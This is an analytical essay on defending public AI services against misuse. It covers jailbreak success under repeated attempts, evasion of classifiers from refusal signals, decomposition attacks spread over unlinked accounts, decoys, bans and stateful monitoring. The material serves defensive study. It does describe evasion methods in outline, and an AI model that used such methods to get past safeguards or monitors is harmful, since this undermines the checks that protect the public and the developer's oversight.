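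Attackers may also mislead the defender on purpose. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) studies defenders who learn an attacker's payoffs from his responses. If he responds as though he wanted something else, the defender usually ends up with the maximin strategy (minimax expressed in gains instead of losses), which she could have worked out without learning anything about him. In the three-level example, an attacker with a prize of 50 could stay away at first, let her conclude that medium safeguards were enough, and attack later.

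Gan and colleagues propose that the defender account for possible deception by committing in advance to a policy that fixes her response to everything she might learn. In their tests, this left her significantly better off than ignoring the deception. The policy helps only if the attacker knows about it and believes she will follow it.

### Combining a forecast with the worst case

A developer who partly trusts her forecast can give the worst case a weight $w$ and the forecast a weight of $1-w$. With a harm of 100, her score for medium safeguards combines an expected loss of 10 with a worst-case loss of 24, and her score for strict ones combines 15.25 with 20:

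$$\text{medium: }10+14w\qquad \text{strict: }15.25+4.75w$$

She should choose strict safeguards if $w$ is above about 0.57. The worst case at every level of safeguards is the same attacker, one who attacks regardless of the safeguards. A weight of 0.57 therefore has the same effect as forecasting that about 59 per cent of attackers are of this kind. If she finds that figure absurd, she should doubt the weight too.

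She could instead keep the forecast and allow for a limited error in it. Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026) combine probabilities and worst cases this way in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, for choices such as medical treatments, where a patient's true measurements may differ from the recorded ones. The decision maker learns about outcomes from data but assumes the worst error within a fixed limit. Harikumar and colleagues prove that raising the limit can never improve the worst-case result, and warn that setting it too low makes a decision look safer than it is.

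In the three-level example, the developer might keep her probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 but allow for every prize being higher than she thinks. If the prizes could be up to 40 per cent higher, the most common attacker's prize would be at most 28. Medium safeguards would still deter him, and her expected loss would stay at 10. If the prizes could be up to 60 per cent higher, his could be as high as 32. Every attacker would then attack medium safeguards, her expected loss would rise to 24, and she should choose strict safeguards instead.

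The switch comes when she allows for an error of more than 50 per cent. A fraud expert may be able to judge whether criminals could value a stolen account at one and a half times her estimate. It is harder to find someone who can judge whether the worst case deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

### The argument from scale

Supporters of worst-case planning can point to the size of a public AI service. Even if only one attacker in 1,000 is of the worst type, the probability that a group of 5,000 includes at least one is

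$$1-(1-0.001)^{5000}\approx 0.993$$

The worst attacker is therefore almost certain to turn up, and it may seem reckless to plan for anyone else.

The calculation is correct, but it shows only that an attacker of the worst type will be present. The expected harm also depends on how many such attackers there are and how often they succeed. Suppose the other attackers all have a prize of 20 and the burden on honest users is 4 or 15 units per attacker, as in the single-attacker example. The developer can expect five attackers of the worst type among the 5,000.

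| Safeguards | Burden on honest users | Expected harm at 100 per success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 20,000 | 100 | 63% |
| Strict | 75,000 | 25 | 22% |

Strict safeguards would prevent 75 units of harm and add 55,000 units to the burden on honest users. When harms add up, as thefts from separate bank accounts do, the near certainty that the worst attacker is present is a poor reason to choose strict safeguards.

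He matters more if he shares what he finds. Suppose he publishes a jailbreak that makes medium safeguards as easy to get past as light ones but doesn't work on strict ones. Attackers with a prize of 20 would start attacking, and the developer would lose a further 60 units per attacker for as long as the jailbreak worked. Strict safeguards would be worth their extra burden if such jailbreaks were available more than about 18 per cent of the time.

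Some harms don't grow in proportion to the number of successful attacks, because a single success does most of the damage. If one attacker starts a pandemic, a second release of the same pathogen may make little difference. The developer should then look at the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, which strict safeguards would cut from 63 to 22 per cent. The safeguards would be worth the extra 55,000 units if the catastrophe caused a loss of more than about 134,000 units.

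These percentages apply if the attackers succeed or fail independently. If they all depended on the same weakness, the chance of at least one success would be about 20 per cent with medium safeguards and 5 per cent with strict ones.

When a single success would be catastrophic, even strict safeguards may not be enough. With 50,000 independent attackers and the same share of the worst type, the chance of at least one success under strict safeguards would be about 92 per cent. To keep that chance below 1 per cent with only 5,000 attackers, the developer would need safeguards that the worst attackers got past less than about one time in 500, instead of one time in 20.

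## What attackers learn from refusals

Most of the calculations so far gave an attack a fixed chance of success. But on a public AI service, an attacker whose request fails can use the refusal to decide what to send next. A refusal here means any visible sign that the model or a classifier has declined or blocked a request.

### Repeated attempts without learning

An attacker gains from repetition even if he learns nothing. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92 per cent. This assumes that all harmful requests are equally likely to be answered. If the chance instead follows a Beta(1,19) distribution across requests, it still averages 5 per cent, but most requests have a lower chance and a few have a much higher one. The share of requests answered within $N$ attempts is then $N/(N+19)$, or 72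 per cent for 50 attempts. This share is lower because the attacker gets answers to the easy requests early and makes his later attempts on the hard ones. To get an answer 95 per cent of the time, he needs 59 attempts if all requests are equally hard and 361 if they vary in this way.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses this idea to forecast what a persistent attacker could achieve. The developer tries each harmful request $n$ times, fits a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results, and extrapolates:

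$$S_N\approx 1-(1-S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

where $S_N$ is the share of requests answered at least once in $N$ attempts. In the example, $\alpha$ is 1. A test with 100 attempts per request would get answers to 84 per cent of them, and the formula would forecast 98.4 per cent for 1,000 attempts. The exact figure is 98.1. A developer who took each measured success rate at face value would treat the other 16 per cent of requests as safe forever, and would still forecast 84 per cent.

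The researchers tested the method on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks and two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on data from 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for forecasts that treated the measured rates as exact. One attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a developer who tests each attack only once may fix the wrong weakness first.

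The paper's formula implies that risk grows more slowly with repetition when $\alpha$ is small, although the paper states the opposite at one point. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unanswered requests to a tenth of its previous value if $\alpha$ is 1, but only to about a third if $\alpha$ is 0.5.

Both models were modest. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a later attempt to model repeated attacks, covers only open-weight models of intermediate size, so neither paper establishes how fast the risk grows for a leading commercial model. The forecasts also assume that nothing, such as an account ban, interrupts the attacker.

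### Learning from each answer

An attacker who learns from each answer needs fewer attempts. Suppose a safeguard follows one of 32 possible rules, all equally likely as far as he knows. Checking them one at a time would take him about 16 requests on average. If he could always choose a request that half of the remaining rules would block, each answer would halve the list, and he would identify the rule in five requests.

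The developer could make the answers less reliable by reversing some of them at random. With $M$ possible rules and a proportion $p$ of answers reversed, information theory puts the number of answers he needs at roughly

$$n\approx\frac{\log_2 M}{1-H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Random noise is a poor defence, whether the developer reverses some answers or only adds refusals. If she randomly reverses a fifth of her answers, the attacker needs about 18 answers to learn from instead of five. But she then refuses a fifth of the honest requests she would otherwise have answered. She also answers a fifth of the harmful requests she would have blocked, so the attacker could skip the learning and keep repeating a harmful request. If she only added refusals, she would refuse honest users just as often, and the attacker would need about eight answers.

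In 2005, Lowd and Meek studied a more realistic problem, in which the classifier doesn't come from a list of 32. Their attacker can send messages to a spam filter and see which ones it blocks. He starts with one blocked message and one permitted message, and wants to find the permitted message closest to the one he would like to send.

How hard it is for an attacker to use refusals to find a permitted message close to the one he wants to send depends on the filter. Lowd and Meek proved that it is easy for linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature of a message and block the message if the total is too high. "Easy" here means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When features can only be present or absent, even working out which ones matter can be computationally intractable, but the attacker can still find a permitted message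 with at most twice as many changes as necessary. Other filters make the task hard. If a filter permitted only two messages and the attacker knew one, he could find the other only by luck or exhaustive search, but such a filter would be useless to honest users.

In Lowd and Meek's experiments, the filters were trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The attacker's median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the type of filter and the number of words he considered. More than half the time, the message he found needed at most 17 per cent more changes than the best possible one. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack never started, which made up 16 per cent of runs for one type of filter and 28 per cent for the other. Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker who knew the subject could succeed with far fewer queries. They left open how well the approach would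 work against a noisy filter or one that its owner retrained often.

A filter that is hard to reconstruct may still be easy to evade. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended an earlier guarantee of efficient evasion to a wider family of classifiers, including some that nobody can efficiently reconstruct. Researchers reported in 2026 that knowing only whether each query had been flagged was enough to defeat classifiers that AI developers had deployed.

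The developer can't visibly refuse a request without giving away that bit, but she may try to make it more expensive. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* states that the company charges for some requests it refuses before giving any output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The charge applies to refusals concerning biology, the development of competing models and the extraction of a model's reasoning, where Anthropic measures few false positives. At a hypothetical price of one cent each, 261,000 queries would cost $2,610. That is little for a well-funded team, but nearly a tenth of the budget that Clymer and colleagues allow a novice.

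### How much an explanation gives away

A refusal that includes an explanation can give an attacker more than one bit of information. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much attackers gain from explanations given to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks such as making payments. A guardrail, here a separate language model, approves or rejects each action the agent proposes. In the main experiment, the attacker is an outsider who can alter what the agent reads and sees every message the guardrail sends after a rejection.

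| Message after a rejection | Attacks that succeeded | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanation, untrained guardrail | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Explanation, trained guardrail | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Without training, the guardrail's explanations raised the attacker's success rate by 9 percentage points and the completion rate for honest tasks by only 1.5. During training, the guardrail faced an attacker who read its messages, and the guardrail's written instructions were revised when a message had helped the attacker. When the researchers hid the messages from the attacker during training, the attacker's success rate in the later test was 39.5 per cent.

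The training also changed which actions the guardrail rejected, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better explanations. A second comparison, with a stronger model as the guardrail, kept the trained decisions and varied only the message. Replacing a fixed message with trained explanations raised the share of honest tasks completed from 60.1 to 86.1 per cent, while the share of attacks that succeeded hardly changed, from 22.6 to 22.1 per cent.

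One of the paper's examples helps explain how this is possible. A tenant asks an agent to adjust a rent payment to match a notice from the landlord, but an attacker has inserted a new account number into the notice. If the guardrail explains what evidence would make a new recipient acceptable, the attacker can forge that evidence. If it instead explains that the tenant authorised a change in the amount but not in the recipient, the agent can correct the payment without the attacker being given anything to forge.

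The guardrail can write that message because it has a protected copy of what the tenant asked for. A chatbot's developer has no such copy when the user may be the attacker. If a toxicologist and a poisoner send the same request, any explanation that helps one rephrase it also helps the other. Man and colleagues did test malicious users, but every request in that experiment was harmful, so it does not measure how much explanations help honest users in that setting. They trained each version of the guardrail only once, and they caution that an attacker who studied the finished guardrail at length might find other failures.

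### Ways of declining a request

A chatbot's developer has other options besides a refusal with or without an explanation.

| Response | What the attacker learns | Cost to honest users | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained refusal | That she blocked him, and part of the reason | No answer, but some guidance | Yes |
| Bare refusal | That she blocked him | No answer and no guidance | Yes |
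| Partial safe answer | Roughly how much detail she allows | Missing detail | Yes, if it admits the omission |
| Visible fallback to a weaker model | That she blocked the stronger model | A weaker answer | Yes |
| Delayed ban | Little until the ban, and then not which request caused it | Loss of the account for unclear reasons | Yes, if the rules warn of it |
| Silently weakened answer | Nothing, unless he notices the drop in quality | A poor answer they may trust | No |
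| Decoy answer | Nothing, until he checks it | A false answer they may act on | No |

Anthropic says it explains refusals and makes fallbacks to another model visible. A refusal from its newer models normally names a policy area, such as cyber or biology, and adds a short explanation, such as that the request "could enable cyber harm". The attacker learns which kind of classifier stopped him, but not what in his request triggered it. Business customers who connect their own software to the models can have refused requests retried on a weaker model. In the company's own apps, the switch is automatic for some subjects, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and a notice shows which model answered. The same page suggests that users whose request fails edit it and try again, which can help attackers as well as honest users.

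When a system falls back to another model instead of refusing, the attacker learns about as much as from an explained refusal and also gets an answer, though only from a model with less dangerous capabilities. Honest users who trigger the fallback get a lower-quality answer. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in one index of economically useful work. Customers who had not set up the fallback got no answer to such requests.

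Refusals without an explanation can harm honest users, who have to guess what went wrong. A security professional might respond by explaining that she has permission to do the work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied legitimate requests from people defending computer systems and found that this can backfire. Models refused 21.8 per cent of requests that mentioned authorisation, but only 13.7 per cent of versions of the same tasks that didn't mention it. Anthropic offers such users verification programmes so they don't have to rely on explanations to get past a classifier.

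A partial safe answer might explain how a disease spreads but leave out laboratory methods. Many honest users need nothing more. However, an attacker could combine several such answers, which is one of the seven routes in Anthropic's ASL-3 report.

If a developer delays a ban, an attacker who has sent 64 requests by then can't tell which of them led to it. But the developer may have answered some of the harmful requests in the meantime. Delay therefore suits attacks that need weeks of steady help, and is dangerous where a single answer could do serious damage.

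Decoys reveal less than refusals, because the attacker doesn't know that he has failed. Security teams have used honeypots, decoy computer systems that occupy and observe intruders, since at least the 1980s. *HoneyTrap* (2026), a research proposal, applies the idea to language models. When a request looks malicious, the system gives a reply that simulates progress but contains nothing harmful, to waste the attacker's time.

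Some decoys would go to honest users, because a classifier flags them too. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 users are attackers, and that the classifier flags nine of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. About 100 honest users would receive decoys along with the nine attackers. A chemist who was wrongly refused would at least know to look elsewhere, but one who received a decoy might follow false instructions. People who knew they might be sent decoys could not rely on any of the developer's answers.

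Anthropic tried a milder form of concealment in June 2026. Fable 5 still answered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, but hidden safeguards limited its effectiveness. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. AI researchers objected that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it wouldn't. Within days, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff", and Fortune quotes its promise that flagged requests would openly fall back to Opus 4.8.

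Concealment also has a drawback for the developer, which would get few complaints about a restriction nobody could see. Users who can see a refusal can complain if it is wrong, and Anthropic says it uses such reports to narrow its safeguards. But a visible safeguard is easier to probe, so the developer may have to block a wider range of requests. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash*, from a little-known news site, says the visible version of Claude's safeguard will produce more false positives, but this is weak evidence that secrecy had kept them down.

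### Publishing the rules or keeping them secret

Developers also reveal information outside their refusals. Anthropic has published a detailed list of what Fable 5's cyber classifiers should block and allow. For example, they should block all malware development and allow log analysis and the repair of known flaws. Other activities are useful to both attackers and defenders. The classifiers should block the riskier of these, such as writing exploits, and will also block many of the less risky ones. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

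An attacker who reads the list learns what Anthropic wants to block, much of which he could have guessed, but not how the classifiers recognise it. Honest users learn which work they can plan to do with the model, and outsiders can argue that Anthropic blocks too much or too little.

Secrecy protects a developer only until attackers find out what she is hiding. In the 32-rule example, keeping the rule secret delays the attacker by only five requests. Secrecy would protect her much more if he needed 100,000 requests, each of which cost him money and might get him caught. This is a reason to publish policies, which a few test requests would reveal anyway, and to withhold the classifier's weights, exact thresholds and scores.

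Monitoring needs both disclosure and secrecy. In the earlier example of hidden monitoring, an attacker with a prize of 50 stayed away only if he thought there was at least a 40 per cent chance that monitoring existed. A developer who keeps her monitoring secret may catch more attackers but will deter fewer. She can announce that she monitors requests without describing what she looks for.

Testers face the same choice with the jailbreaks they find. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends withholding the exact prompts and code from the public. Developers should learn the general weakness and which safety property it affects, but not the test items, because they might train the model to handle those items without making it safer in general. Authorised auditors should have controlled access to the full evidence, so that nobody has to rely on a developer's own account of the results.

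### Why attackers may hold back their best methods

Developers also learn from attacks, because each use of a jailbreak gives them a chance to notice it and block it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a 2026 essay, argues that some attackers may therefore be saving their strongest methods for more capable models. If so, developers who judge their safeguards by the attacks they observe will overestimate how well those safeguards work.

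The essay supports this with a simple model. An attacker has a jailbreak that he can use now or after $\Delta$ months. The chance that it still works halves every $h$ months, because the developer improves her safeguards or somebody else finds and reports it. Meanwhile the AI's capability doubles every $\tau$ months, and each doubling adds as much to the value of the jailbreak as it is worth today. The expected value of waiting is

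$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

which is highest at

$$\Delta^*=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau\right)$$

The essay sets $\tau$ at 4.3 months, based on the research organisation METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete. With that value, waiting is worthwhile only if the half-life is more than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Expected value compared with using it now |
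|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 3.4 |

A bounty would have to compete with the figures in the last column, and not just with what the jailbreak is worth today.

The conclusion is sensitive to the assumption about value, and the essay acknowledges that value might level off or grow faster than it assumes. If value doubled with each doubling of capability, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life of 12 months would wait forever. If today's models already did all that he needed, he would use the jailbreak immediately. In addition, METR's figure measures task length, which may be a poor guide to what a criminal can earn.

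The attacker in this model is also very patient. A real one may run out of money, lose interest or be arrested. If the chance that he is still active halves every four months, and the jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the combined half-life is three months, and his best delay falls from 13 months to about a day. The argument is therefore more plausible for the well-funded groups the essay focuses on than for individual criminals. Even they might use a jailbreak sparingly now and keep it for later.

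Nobody has published good measurements of $h$. The essay compares jailbreaks with secret software flaws, for which it cites an estimated median survival of about five years. But developers replace their models far more often than every five years, and a jailbreak may not work on the next model. Results in the *AI Security Leaderboard* suggest that survival varies between developers. Testers found no universal jailbreaks in the latest Claude and GPT models or in the versions before them. They found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 but none in Grok 4.5. In each of the other four subjects, they found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. These are counts, so they don't show whether any particular jailbreak survived the update.

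Cyberattacks offer some evidence that attackers keep methods secret, but not that they wait for better targets. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites a count of 884 software flaws first known to have been exploited in 2025. Attackers had used about 29 per cent of them on or before the day they were officially published. Some attackers must have known about many of these flaws before the public did, but they were already using them rather than saving them for better targets.

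The same paper gives another reason strong methods rarely appear in public records. Attackers choose the cheapest reliable way to reach their goal, and stolen passwords or bribed insiders are often cheaper than a secret flaw. An attacker who can get what they want from a model with weaker safeguards doesn't need a difficult jailbreak. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots, describes a similar belief among security researchers that attackers who suspect a decoy try cheap, known methods before risking a new one.

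A developer who sees no strong jailbreaks in use can't tell whether attackers are saving them, don't need them or don't have any. Her paid testers are a better guide to what is possible, since they earn their bonuses by using what they find. If strong attacks began within days of the release of a much more capable model, attackers had probably prepared them in advance, because new methods would take longer to develop.

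## Anonymous attackers: linking requests, accounts and identities

An attacker who searches for a jailbreak by trial and error triggers refusals, which a developer can use to decide whom to ban. But on a public AI service, the attacker can often come back under another name, in which case a ban only forces him to get a new identity.

This weakens deterrence. In an earlier example, an attacker who stood to gain 1 from attacking the strict filter stayed away if he put his chance of being caught above 5 per cent, because he would lose 20 if caught. If the only penalty is a ban and he loses 0.5 by opening a new account, he expects a net gain of 0.5 even when he is certain that the developer will catch him.

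### The cost of a new identity

Suppose that each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, and that the developer bans an account after every five refusals. The attacker receives his $j$th ban before he succeeds only if his first $5j$ attempts all fail. If $p$ is the chance of success and $k$ the number of refusals that lead to a ban, the expected number of bans before his first success is

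$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}(1-p)^{jk}=\frac{(1-p)^k}{1-(1-p)^k}$$

which here is about 3.4. If a new account takes two hours to set up, the bans add 6.8 hours to his work. If identity checks raise that to 40 hours, they add 137 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time work.

The developer could also ban people sooner. The last column of the table covers honest users who each send 1,000 requests, assuming the safeguards wrongly refuse one request in 1,000 on average.

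| Ban after | Expected bans before success | Time lost at 2 hours per account | Time lost at 40 hours per account | Honest users banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal | 19 | 38 hours | 760 hours | 63% |
| 5 refusals | 3.4 | 6.8 hours | 137 hours | 0.4% |
| 20 refusals | 0.6 | 1.1 hours | 22 hours | Almost none |

Banning after one refusal instead of five makes the attacker do five to six times as much work, but it also bans most of these honest users. The identity check makes him do 20 times as much work to recover from each ban, without banning more honest users. An honest user with a passport may need only minutes to pass a check that takes an attacker 40 hours to get around.

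The number of bans an attacker can expect also depends on how many answers one success gives him. A novice who needs 84 answers, and has to start a new search for each, can expect 1,596 refusals and about 319 bans. Even if each new account took only two hours, he would lose 638 hours. If his first success gives him a universal jailbreak, he is banned 3.4 times on average and can then get the other 83 answers for as long as the jailbreak works.

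### Evaluating bans separately

Clymer and colleagues would measure the effect of bans in two parts. In the main evaluation, the developer leaves testers' accounts open, but tells a tester when she would have banned him and adds a penalty to his recorded time. The penalty lowers his score, so he still has a reason to avoid behaviour that leads to bans. If testers kept losing access, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be more volatile.

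A separate red team helps the developer set the size of the penalty. In this "ban evaluation", the testers try to get past the identity checks that stop a banned user from opening a new account. The paper's example of such a check is login.gov, the US government's sign-in service. Testers can't legally do everything a criminal might, so experts estimate how long the illegal routes would take. She needs to repeat the evaluation only when the identity checks change, and may be able to rely on existing studies.

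If getting a new identity took 40 hours in the ban evaluation, a tester who triggered three bans in the main evaluation would have 120 hours added to his time. The evaluation would therefore reflect differences in luck and skill. In the example above, 23 per cent of attackers succeed before their first ban, and 8 per cent are banned at least ten times.

A single penalty for every ban would also hide differences between attackers. If half of all attackers could replace an identity in two hours and the other half needed 78, the average would still be 40 hours, but bans would hardly slow the first half. Some attackers could also buy a verified account instead of spending time on a replacement. If each account cost $200 on the black market, 3.4 bans would cost about $680, a small part of the $30,000 that the paper allows a novice. The price could change while the identity checks stayed the same,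 so a developer would be wise to repeat the evaluation more often than the paper requires.

### Why a safeguard needs memory

Bans that depend on refusals don't affect an attacker whose requests all look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

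A stateless safeguard judges each request alone, while a stateful one also uses earlier requests. La Malfa and colleagues prove that no stateless safeguard can guarantee both zero failures and usefulness if the same request is harmless in one context and completes a harm in another. For example, a new employee might need to ask when the night guard at an office finishes his shift, but the same answer could complete the plan of a burglar who has already asked about the alarm and the safe.

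The proof compares the two conversations:

1. A stateless safeguard sees only the question about the guard, so it must answer with the same probability, $p$, in both conversations.
2. The burglar can send his earlier questions whatever replies he gets, so he can always reach the last one. An answer then completes the harm, which means that the safeguard fails with a probability of at least $p$. To guarantee zero failures, the developer must set $p$ to 0.
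3. The safeguard then always refuses the new employee too, and he gets no help.

If the developer accepts some failures, she can choose a value of $p$ between 0 and 1. Answering half the time would give the employee half the help he could have had and let the burglar succeed at least half the time. The theorem applies only to ambiguous requests, which can serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A stateless safeguard can still be useful for other requests, unless every useful conversation depends on at least one ambiguous request.

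A safeguard that looks back over a fixed number of requests has the same problem. Suppose it checks the last 30, and two conversations differ only in their first request, which falls just outside that window. If that request determines whether an answer now would be dangerous, the safeguard still has to treat both conversations alike, so the argument from the stateless case applies again. A longer window fails in the same way in a longer conversation.

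The proof assumes that the window contains only the user's requests. If it also contained the safeguard's replies, these could carry information forward from earlier requests. La Malfa and colleagues propose carrying this information in a running record called a watchman, which the safeguard updates after every request. A safeguard with a watchman can be useful and never fail if the watchman always distinguishes histories after which an answer is safe from those after which it isn't. The proof also relies on their earlier assumption that answering is safe whenever an honest user needs an answer.

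An exact watchman can need a very large number of states. If a harm requires $m$ pieces, the user may already have asked for any of $2^m$ combinations of them, and the watchman needs a separate state for each. If two combinations shared a state, some later series of requests would complete the harm after one combination but not after the other. With 10 pieces there are 1,024 states, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

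This takes little memory, because the watchman can record each piece with a single yes or no, so 30 pieces need only 30 bits. Recognising when a new request completes a harm may be harder. If knowing whether one combination is dangerous revealed nothing about the others, a watchman with 30 recorded pieces might have to check more than a billion combinations. But if adding a piece never makes a dangerous combination safe, one check of everything in the record is enough. Many real harms probably have a structure like this, though the developer still needs a reliable way to make that one check.

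A real watchman will sometimes mistake a dangerous history for a safe one. If the probability of this mistake is at most $\delta$ per request, the chance of a failure over $N$ requests is at most $N\delta$. With an error rate of one in 1,000, that limit is 5 per cent over 50 requests. Over 1,000 requests it reaches 100 per cent, so it no longer provides any guarantee. The error rate must also hold for the history that the watchman is most likely to misjudge, because an attacker can aim for mistakes that rarely come up by chance.

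### A benchmark of stateful defences

Brown and colleagues built a benchmark to test how well safeguards can detect attacks that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests. It needed questions that an attacker couldn't answer without a strong model and that a well-protected model would refuse. They had GPT-4.1 write thousands of candidates, then kept those that:

- several strong models without effective safeguards answered in the same way
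- a safety-trained Claude model refused
- weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

About 1 per cent survived, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions on biology. A smaller set covers cybersecurity.

The attacker in the tests is a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, which scores little better than chance on the biology questions. It can send requests to a stronger model and combine the answers. When the attacker sent the questions directly to GPT-5, GPT-5 answered only 1.3 per cent correctly, mainly because it refused. When the attacker requested parts of the answer instead, the attacker got 50.6 per cent of the questions right.

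How much the attacker gains depends heavily on the model he already has. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open-weight model, answered 73 per cent of the questions alone and did no better with GPT-5's help, so a stateful defence on GPT-5 would have prevented very little. Multiple-choice questions are also a rough measure of danger, because someone who can pick the right answer from a list may be unable to carry out the task.

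Brown and colleagues measured detection by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a harmful item above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard filter that checked single requests scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on requests for parts of a harmful task. After further training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

They then tried two defences that follow a user across conversations. The first looked at the user's most recent requests, which worked when about half of an attacker's requests were harmful but failed when harmful requests were rare. The second kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from the user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small model as the judge, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger one. Memory therefore seems to help more when the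 judge can reason about the history.

The detectors raised many false alarms. The table shows how many flags were right when the developer set each detector to catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases.

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Correct flags, single requests | Correct flags, user histories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |

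Even in the best of these cases, the stateful defence flagged more than four honest users for every attacker. The paper uses "false-positive rate" to mean the share of flags that are wrong, but the term usually means the share of honest users that a detector flags.

Comparing the two columns probably also exaggerates the benefit of memory, because they measure different things. The single-request figures fall as harmful requests become rarer, because there are fewer to find. The user-history figures depend on how many of the users in the test were attackers. Attackers are probably much rarer on a public service than in the test, so an even larger share of the flags would be wrong. The defence in the benchmark refuses all further requests from a flagged user, but with this many errors, a developer would do better to look more closely at flagged users.

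*Magnet* (2026) also finds that checking each session separately fails when an attacker spreads a goal over several. It recommends tracking what each user has got the system to produce over time, instead of guessing what the user intends. It warns that some simple ways of compressing a user's history lose the relevant information when the history is very noisy.

### Requests from unlinked accounts

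All of these defences depend on the developer being able to tell which requests come from the same person. La Malfa and colleagues treat a group of cooperating attackers as a single attacker, but in their model the defender sees the whole group's requests in one history. If the requests come from accounts that the developer can't link, each account has its own short history. In the extreme case, each history contains one request, and a safeguard with a perfect memory for each account would presumably do no better than one with no memory.

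*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this inference formal support. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful task. They may belong to three honest people or to one attacker who will combine the answers elsewhere. The developer sees the same requests in both cases, so any safeguard that relies on those requests has to treat the two cases the same way. More computing power or a better classifier doesn't help, because the developer still can't tell whether one person will combine the answers.

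The developer can still stop the attack by refusing one of the parts, but she then also refuses honest users who ask for it. Suppose that for every attacker who asks for the rarest part, 10 honest users do too. If she can't tell them apart, she has to refuse all 10 to be sure of stopping him. Refusing at random half the time would halve both his chance of success and the burden on them.

Sun and colleagues tested this with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. To disrupt every task, even an ideal defender would have had to refuse 17.5 per cent of those honest requests. They then limited defences to refusing at most 1 per cent of these requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones. None of the ten policies they tried, including a baseline with no defence, stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that the defences hadn't seen before, attackers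 succeeded on the first attempt at least 99 per cent of the time.

The result depends on honest users and attackers looking alike. If honest requests for a capability mostly come from established accounts, the developer can be stricter with new ones and refuse few honest people. In the theoretical analysis, this advantage disappeared once attackers could retry freely and learn from refusals. It could return if each retry needed a new identity that cost something. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend linking identities reliably, imposing a cost on new ones, or controlling how people use the answers. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers chose how to group honest requests into accounts, so the experiments don't show how often real attackers and honest users look alike.

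*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) is more optimistic. Its attacker can also open unlimited accounts, but its defender runs AI agents for tens of thousands of users and monitors what the agents do as well as what the users ask. This difference may explain part of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues limit their impossibility result to defenders without independent records of what happens when a program runs, because such records can contain evidence that the requests don't. A developer whose agents break into computers for an attacker may notice that several accounts are working on the same target, but she has no such evidence if a chatbot gives out information that the attacker uses elsewhere.

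Real attackers also don't always hide well. Brown and colleagues point to a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers split their intrusions into requests that looked plausible on their own, and Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by identifying and banning their accounts. Anthropic's report doesn't specify how the attackers divided the work between accounts. The case therefore shows that account-level enforcement can work, but not that it works against someone who keeps his accounts unlinked. Opening and switching between many accounts can itself look unusual, which gives the developer another sign to look for.

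### Verified access

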